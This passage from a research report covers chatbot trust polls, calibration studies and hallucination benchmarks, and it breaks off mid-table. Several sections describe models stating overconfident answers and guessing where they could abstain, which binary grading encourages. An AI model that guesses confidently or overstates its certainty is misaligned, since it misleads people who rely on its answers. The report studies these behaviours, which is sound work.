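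In the United States, trust has not kept pace with use. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025, the month of Edelman's poll, and then softened while use continued to rise. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who are the most likely to use chatbots. According to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*, a Quinnipiac University poll found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% about a year later, but 76% trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. These polls don't rule out a positive effect of experience, because bad news about jobs or data centres could outweigh any trust that people gain from using a chatbot. They do show that any such effect is too weak to determine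 the national trend.

A cleaner test would give a chatbot to a random half of a group for several months and then compare trust between the two halves, but none of these studies did that. Together, they make it likely that trust encourages use, but they don't prove Edelman's claim about the effect of use. When researchers followed users over time, trust fell about as readily as it rose.

### What the differences between countries can show

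Too much differs between China and the United States to treat the 55-point gap between them as a natural experiment. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where Edelman's Chinese respondents live, so they and the Americans were largely judging different products. Accuracy can also vary with language, because models learn from much more text in some languages than in others. Edelman didn't test any answers, so the poll can't show whether Chinese users trust AI more because it serves them better.

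How often people use AI doesn't explain the ranking well either. Employees in Brazil and China are about equally likely to use AI every week, yet trust is 20 points higher in China. The other three countries have lower use and lower trust, but the five countries form only two clusters, which also differ in wealth and many other ways.

Chinese respondents may be more trusting in general, or more reluctant to express distrust in a survey. In the same poll, 84% of them trusted technology influencers to tell the truth about generative AI, almost as many as trusted AI itself. In the United States, 27% trusted these influencers. Some trust in AI may also carry over from familiar devices and apps. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), which develops a trust questionnaire from surveys in China and the United States, discusses research on this "trust transfer". Like the differences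 found in the Melbourne–KPMG survey, the country figures reflect differences between respondents more than the reliability of chatbots.

### Comparing confidence with the truth

Trust in a chatbot is warranted when it matches how often the chatbot's answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people's trust met this standard, using 301 American participants and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and Google's PaLM 2.

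The researchers had each model answer questions and recorded its internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability the model gives to the letter it picks, compared with the other letters. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then asked the model to explain its answer. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct, seeing only the questions and explanations, not the model's internal confidence. The researchers could then compare the participants' confidence and the model's with whether the answers were correct.

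They summarised the mismatch as expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone judges 100 answers. They are 90% confident in 60 of the answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. They are 60% confident in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The person is overconfident about the 60 answers and underconfident about the 40, but ECE counts both gaps as errors. Their average confidence is 78% and 71% of the answers are right, so they are overconfident by only 7 points overall.

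Someone can have a low ECE without being able to spot the wrong answers. If this person had said "71%" every time, their ECE would be zero, but their confidence wouldn't help decide which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

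| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, participants | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Discrimination, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, participants | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the participants' ECE and the model's. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mainly because participants overestimated the answers' reliability. For GPT-4o mini it was only about 2 points, partly because that model was itself miscalibrated, with too little confidence in its answers. For all three models, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities were a much better guide.

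The choice of questions probably exaggerates participants' overconfidence in GPT-4o mini. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of the selected ones, so a participant who had a fair idea of its usual accuracy would still have looked overconfident. PaLM 2 scored about the same on the selected questions as on the full set, so the selection can't explain the large error for that model.

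These are old models, and their successors answer more such questions correctly. That alone could make people's trust more warranted, without their learning anything about when chatbots fail. Someone who always feels 95% sure of a chatbot's answers will be well calibrated once 95% of them are right, even if they are no better at noticing the wrong ones.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

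In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words, the short one had 34, and the shortest kind had about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words raised participants' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for doing so, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

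Expressions of doubt had a more useful effect. Participants gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". The researchers estimated that always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would lower participants' ECE from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini, and raise their discrimination to between 0.65 and 0.69.

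The researchers simulated this after the event by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match, so no participant used a chatbot that consistently expressed its uncertainty accurately. Such a chatbot might work even better, as people learned that its warnings were reliable, or people might stop reading the warnings.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence made participants' confidence better calibrated, but it didn't make their answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't give participants the right one, although outside a laboratory a doubtful user can look it up.

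Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound more certain than their internal probabilities warrant. Human raters may reward detailed and convincing explanations during post-training, or a model that has already produced an answer may then generate whatever text best supports it.

### Asking a model how sure it is

In Edelman's poll, between 51% of respondents in Germany and 72% in Brazil said that more transparency about possible inaccuracies would increase their enthusiasm for generative AI or their use of it. Users can't normally see a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask it how confident it is. Several studies in 2026 tested whether the reply is a usable guide to the model's accuracy.

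*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one test, they had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and state their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34% confidence, but the true probability was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 81%, but the true probability was 92%. Their confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the true probability did. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this test, with an average expected calibration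 error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

Newer models still differ widely in how overconfident they are. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested on a benchmark of questions with images were overconfident, by between 10 and 60 points. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to its true accuracy. On a text benchmark, answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, so stated confidence was useful for ranking answers even where it was wrong as a probability.

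However, confidence is useful for ranking answers only if it varies enough from one answer to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 90% confident in nearly all its answers. In the harder version of the test, which buried the relevant evidence, its average confidence in those answers was 98%, and 81% of them were right. At least 22 of its wrong answers had a confidence of 90% or more, and only four had a confidence between 60% and 89%. A user who checked only the answers it was less sure of would have missed most of its errors. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

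*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found, across 15 models and 200 questions, that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second best model at filling gaps in proofs, but its expected calibration error was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating, its error was below one point, so that rating was worth acting on in that task, though the same rating from another model might not have been.

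In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, research mathematics. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates were far too high, though they tended to be higher for the conjectures it did settle. Letting the model choose the problems makes overconfidence more likely, since it tends to pick those whose difficulty it underestimates.

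Chat training seems to be part of the cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after post-training. Post-training and the chat format together made the models more accurate but raised their average expected calibration error (ECE) by about 16 points. The researchers then showed each model the same answer as its own reply and as a suggestion from the user. When asked for a percentage, the models were on average 18 points more confident in the answer presented as their own. This is consistent with models tending to stick to answers they have already given. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to present a chatbot's answer as one's own suggestion before asking how likely it is to be right.

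### Whether experienced users judge answers better

If experience brought warranted trust, experienced users would accept right answers and question wrong ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came close to testing this. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

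Access to other sources did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on their prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Such trust isn't calibrated, because it doesn't vary with the chance of an error. A warm style also led participants to agree with the chatbot more often when it was wrong.

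Participants who knew more about chatbots got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. This is the best evidence here that something a user can learn improves their judgement, but a person can use a chatbot every day without learning much about its weaknesses. Knowing the subject may also help less than people expect. In the GPT-3.5 experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the rest.

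Participants in *The Decision to Verify* also earned £0.10 per question, so they had less reason to check than people do when something important depends on the answer. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, much more often than most people would expect from their own use. Someone whose chatbot is nearly always right about everyday matters may sensibly stop checking it, and will then be unlikely to notice when it gets a harder question wrong in the same confident tone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed this kind of error with ChatGPT itself, in a small study where participants thought aloud as they worked. ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases the participant's final answer agreed with it. Participants said that they judged its reliability by its explanations and sources, and that they noticed when it contradicted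 itself.

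## Benchmarks of factual accuracy, 2023–2025

Chatbot users miss many errors, so the evidence on reliability has to come from tests with known answers. Four of the best known are TruthfulQA, Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, and OpenAI's SimpleQA and PersonQA. Journalists and companies quote a "hallucination rate" from all but TruthfulQA, but these rates measure different things, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on another.

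### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. One is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, replied that it can help. A model that learns by imitating text also learns the misconceptions in that text. To select questions that were hard for GPT-3, the researchers tested their first ones on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model.

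In TruthfulQA, the researchers graded the answers themselves and counted an answer as truthful if it made no false statement. A model that always answered "I don't know" would therefore score 100%, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative. GPT-3 at its best was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

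Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

These scores are now out of date. GPT-3 had only been pretrained, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in their training text, and a high score today would be weak evidence of accuracy on other questions.

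### Vectara's leaderboard and supplied texts

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, has run its hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It asks each model to summarise a set of unpublished articles. Vectara's own hallucination-detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the reported rate is a share of summaries, not of individual statements. Abstention matters little because each article contains everything its summary needs.

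The detector checks whether the article supports the summary, not whether the summary is true. It can flag a correct statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, if the article doesn't mention it, and pass a mistake that the summary repeats from the article. The detector can also misjudge whether a summary is supported. In the Vectara paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues give the limits of automatic detection as a reason for developing their methods further.

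Vectara later replaced its articles with a larger and harder set, so rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. According to AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone*, the new set has about 7,700 long articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. In early results, Google's flagship Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, compared with 3.3% for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists May 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.8% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0% for its large Claude Opus 4.7. The larger models may add more from their own knowledge, which the test counts against them even when they are right.

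### SimpleQA and obscure facts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions that models answer without a supplied text. Annotators wrote each question to have a single short answer that doesn't change over time, such as the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold. A second annotator had to reach the same answer independently. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

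The annotators also saw four answers from OpenAI models, usually versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the four was wrong. This makes the test much harder than a random sample of questions. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the test's writers keep the 100 it got wrong and 50 of the others, its error rate on the test is 67%, compared with 10% on the full set.

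An OpenAI model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer that includes a wrong claim is incorrect even if the claim is hedged, such as one that names the right footballer but adds that another man may also have scored.

OpenAI (2025) reported SimpleQA results for its models o3 and o4-mini in the models' system card, a report on safety tests. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from four companies on the same questions. The table includes some shares calculated from the published scores.

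| Model | Tested by | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wei and colleagues | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | Wei and colleagues | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Kalai and colleagues | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | Kalai and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kalai and colleagues | 37% | 30% | 33% |
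| Gemini 3 Pro | Kalai and colleagues | 71% | 28% | 1% |

GPT-4o got more questions right than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also got far more wrong, because it almost never abstained. To combine the two results in one number, Wei and colleagues used an F-score:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (questions asked + questions attempted)

GPT-4o has an F-score of 38 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 35, on a scale of 0 to 100. The formula penalizes guesses that are very unlikely to be right, but it still rewards many that are probably wrong. An extra attempt with probability p of being right adds one to the bottom of the fraction and an average of 2p to the top, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half of F. For GPT-4o, that means any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers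 instead.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later found wrong reference answers, repetitive questions and an uneven mix of topics in SimpleQA, and cut it to 1,000 questions in a revised version, *SimpleQA Verified*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the revised test with an F-score of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5.

### PersonQA and the step from o1 to o3

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of questions about people, based on public facts. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI seems to have shared no further details, so outsiders can't check the questions or the grading. The test became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated twice as often on it as o1, an earlier reasoning model.

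| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 75% | 64% | 43% |

OpenAI published only the first two rows. They don't add up to 100% for either model, so they are presumably shares of all the questions, with abstentions making up most or all of the rest. If so, for every 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 attempted 63, and o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1.

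Whether o3 was less reliable than o1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. If it loses half as many, o3 scores 42.5 and o1 scores 39. o4-mini ranks last under any penalty because it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than either. OpenAI attributes this to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

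OpenAI explained the o3 result by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. It did not explain why the newer model was readier to answer, and said that more research was needed. Willison found the result interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines.

### One model, several error rates

In Vectara's test, 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries contained an unsupported statement. On SimpleQA, it answered 28% of the questions incorrectly and almost never abstained. If "hallucination rate" means the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, as it does in GPT-5.5's 86% figure, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on SimpleQA would be over 90%.

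The contrast is wider for GPT-5, which got 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrong but only 4.5% of its claims wrong in OpenAI's test on prompts like those real users write. In OpenAI's test, the model could search the web, the prompts hadn't been selected for difficulty, and every easy claim in a long answer counted towards the total. SimpleQA mostly measures recall of facts about obscure subjects. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models score close to 100% on it, presumably by looking up the answers.

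A good score on short questions doesn't guarantee accuracy in longer answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When PersonQA is scored only by the number of right answers, o3 beats o1 by 12 points, and its additional wrong answers do not lower its score. Kalai and colleagues described how this kind of scoring rewards guessing. Their 2025 account added this incentive to a theory of pretraining errors that goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

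Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect to score p − L(1 − p) by answering. Answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% sure, the choice looks like this:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Expected score for abstaining | Answer only if more confident than |
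|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used ordinary right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so it may also reward guessing.

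Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Earlier work by Wei and colleagues suggested that this method would work. They asked models the same question 100 times and found that the answers the models gave most consistently were more often right.

The method cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Right answers fell for the other three models too. A developer who judged the method by accuracy would therefore reject it, despite the drop in GPT-5's errors.

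Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. With the penalty stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tried. When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Open rubrics also changed how GPT-5-mini and o4-mini compared. Under the usual instructions, o4-mini again got more questions right, but when the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

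Stating the penalty wasn't enough to make models cautious. Without the two-answer method, all four larger models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

### Replies to the argument

Most of the replies accept that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in real chatbots this explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds two other causes that new scoreboards would not fix. One, which Steyvers and colleagues also suggested, is that human raters reward confident replies. The other is that models cannot reliably distinguish a gap in their knowledge from an ambiguous question.

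The SimpleQA results also suggest that developers have considerable freedom to release models that abstain, although accuracy leaderboards may push them towards models that guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35% of questions and GPT-4o on 1%, even though Anthropic and OpenAI competed on the same public leaderboards. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more often than o4-mini, before the benchmarks had changed. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and the company has some interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on how the whole field grades models.

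CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) raised a different objection, using the paper to argue that AI companies' tests don't measure what matters in a newsroom. Better marking wouldn't solve this, because a test can penalise wrong answers correctly and still contain questions that are irrelevant to journalists' work. Kalai and colleagues concede that their own proposal may also fall short in ordinary use, where people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty may still guess without that instruction.

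### Scores in late 2026

Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers, including *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers. The other shares in this table are calculated from the scores Artificial Analysis publishes.

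| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave four to five times as many wrong answers. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer it, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer otherwise. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

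When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 understates the progress made in that year.

### The trend, and whether trust could have followed it

Between 2024 and 2026 the best models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 both got 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrong, and o3, released between them, got 51% wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, called the industry's reduction in failures since ChatGPT's release only moderate. That fairly describes the results of OpenAI's main models on this test.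 OpenAI's clearest gain was among its small models, and it came almost entirely from GPT-5-mini's abstentions. The larger gains in correct answers came later, with Gemini 3 Pro and the models of 2026.

These tests produced conflicting rankings, which made it hard to tell which chatbot was the most reliable. Haas and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared 37 models and ranked two versions of GPT-5 highest for controlling hallucination. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark, an Anthropic model had the highest net score, while xAI's Grok 4 had the most correct answers.

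Stated trust didn't follow the improvement either. It fell between 2022 and 2024 in the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice. In Edelman's later polls, it rose far more in Brazil than in the United States. People in both countries could use many of the same models, so a shared change in reliability can't explain the difference.

The improvement would have been hard for people to notice in their own use. Suppose someone checks 20 of a chatbot's answers every month, and its error rate per answer falls from 10% to 5%. They will find an average of two mistakes a month before the change and one a month after it. If they compare one month from each period, there is a 39% chance that they find at least as many mistakes in the later one. Most people check less carefully than this, and their questions change from month to month.

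News headlines in April 2025 were about o3 and o4-mini hallucinating more than earlier models. Both models did so on PersonQA, but o3 also answered more of the questions correctly, which readers would not have learned from the headlines alone.

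## Whether benchmark error rates apply to what people ask chatbots

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking got 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrong in the company's own test, but only 4.5% of its claims were wrong on prompts like those ChatGPT users write. An ordinary person's experience could be closer to either figure, depending on what they ask. Benchmark writers choose questions for reasons other than how well they match what people ask, such as having one short answer that a grader can mark.

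### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, instead of asking people to recall their conversations. Six of the seven researchers held positions at OpenAI.

None of the researchers read the messages. An OpenAI program first removed personal details, and a small language model, gpt-5-mini, then assigned each message to a topic. The model was given up to ten earlier messages as well, because a request such as "10 more" makes no sense without them. To check the labels, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

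The sample leaves out users who were under 18, weren't logged in, had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, or were on a business or university plan. It also leaves out deleted conversations, and because people are probably more likely to delete a conversation about an illness or a marriage than one about a recipe, the study may undercount sensitive subjects. Taking one message from each conversation may undercount long conversations.

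The table lists the five largest topics in mid-2025 and the closest match for each among the tests described so far. Small talk, role play and unclear messages make up most of the rest.

| Topic | Share of messages | Examples | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, a workout plan | None |
| Writing | 24% | Editing an email, translating, summarising | Vectara's, for summaries |
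| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes | SimpleQA, PersonQA, TruthfulQA |
| Multimedia | 7% | Creating or analysing an image | None |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, calculations | AA-Omniscience, for facts about software |

At most a quarter of the messages resemble SimpleQA's questions, and most of those are probably easier. The researchers' example of seeking information is asking for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are quick to look up. SimpleQA, by contrast, includes only questions that an OpenAI model failed to answer correctly at least once.

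Vectara's test is closer to ordinary writing requests. About two thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to change a text the user has supplied, and adding unsupported information is a typical error in that task. But Vectara uses long articles on subjects such as law and medicine, while many users paste in an email. Practical guidance, the largest topic of ChatGPT messages, has no matching benchmark, because the quality of advice such as a workout plan depends on who is asking.

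Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year, while total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of such requests grew more than eightfold. ChatGPT's reputation for getting facts wrong clearly did not put people off. This may be because its answers had improved or because asking it was easier than searching. Chatterji and colleagues found that use also grew among people who had signed up long before, which they credit to both better models and users gradually discovering new things to ask.

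### Shares of people and shares of requests

Pew's 2026 survey gives a different impression of what people use chatbots for. Gottfried and colleagues asked American chatbot users whether they ever used one for each of several purposes.

| Purpose | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed users only) | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% |
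| Medical advice | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% |
| News | 27% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Companionship | 8% |

Pew's figures count people who have made a type of request at least once. A fifth of users have sought emotional support, yet Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection. Both can be right if people seek emotional support much less often than they ask for facts. The samples also differ, since Pew asked Americans about all chatbots and the ChatGPT sample is worldwide.

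The difference matters most for medical questions. In the ChatGPT study, questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care account for less than 10% of messages, because they and requests for creative ideas together make up about a third of practical guidance. A high error rate on medical questions would therefore have little effect on a chatbot's average error rate, but it would affect 42% of its users.

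The mix of tasks also varies between products. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concern programming, and compare this with the 33% that Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found for work-related Claude conversations. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 4.2% is a share of all messages, including personal ones. Technical help of every kind made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025, so programming is about three times as common in Claude's work conversations, or somewhat more. Even if ChatGPT and Claude were equally accurate at every task, their users would encounter different numbers of errors.

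### How the mix changes the average

A chatbot's overall error rate is the average of its rates on each type of request, weighted by how often people make that request. Suppose someone's requests fall into three types, with these invented numbers:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Error rate | Errors per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a text | 50% | 2% | 1 |
| Everyday facts | 30% | 10% | 3 |
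| Obscure facts | 20% | 40% | 8 |
| All requests | 100% | 12% | 12 |

A test of only obscure facts would give an error rate of 40%, which is correct for those facts but more than three times this person's overall rate of 12%. The overall rate doesn't show that two thirds of the errors come from a fifth of the requests.

The average error rate can also rise even when the chatbot improves. Suppose a new model cuts every error rate by a quarter, to 1.5%, 7.5% and 30%. The user is impressed and asks about obscure facts more often, so these make up 40% of requests and the other two types 30% each. The overall error rate is now 14.7%, up from 12%. The user's trust might then fall for a sound reason, even though the chatbot has improved on all three types of request.

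The real task shares can't go into this calculation yet because Vectara's rate is per summary, SimpleQA's is per question, and nobody has a comparable rate for practical guidance. The rate for each type of task would also have to come from questions as difficult as the ones people actually ask.

### Errors on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

A simpler method is to grade answers to real prompts. OpenAI did this for four models in its GPT-5 system card, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and also tested the models on SimpleQA. They could search the web for the ordinary prompts but not for SimpleQA.

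| Model | SimpleQA questions wrong | Claims wrong, ordinary prompts | Answers with a major error, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Some of the SimpleQA scores differ from earlier published ones, partly because OpenAI tested the latest versions of its older models.

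ChatGPT sent most questions to the faster gpt-5-main, whose claims were wrong about twice as often as gpt-5-thinking's. The error rate for a typical user in August 2025 was therefore probably closer to gpt-5-main's 9.6% of claims. Someone who checked 20 answers from each model would have found major errors in about four from GPT-4o and two from gpt-5-main.

SimpleQA also understated how much the models had improved on ordinary prompts. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly fell by 13%, while the share of wrong claims on ordinary prompts fell by 65%. SimpleQA did not rank the models reliably either. On that test, o3 and gpt-5-main were one point apart, but on ordinary prompts o3 gave nearly twice as many answers with a major error.

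Web search may explain much of the difference between the tests. OpenAI published no results for ordinary prompts without search, but it ran two public tests, LongFact and FActScore, with and without it. LongFact asks for detailed answers about concepts or objects, including people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. Two charts from the GPT-5 release, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show the share of claims that were wrong.

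| Test | gpt-5-thinking, with search | gpt-5-thinking, without | o3, with search | o3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
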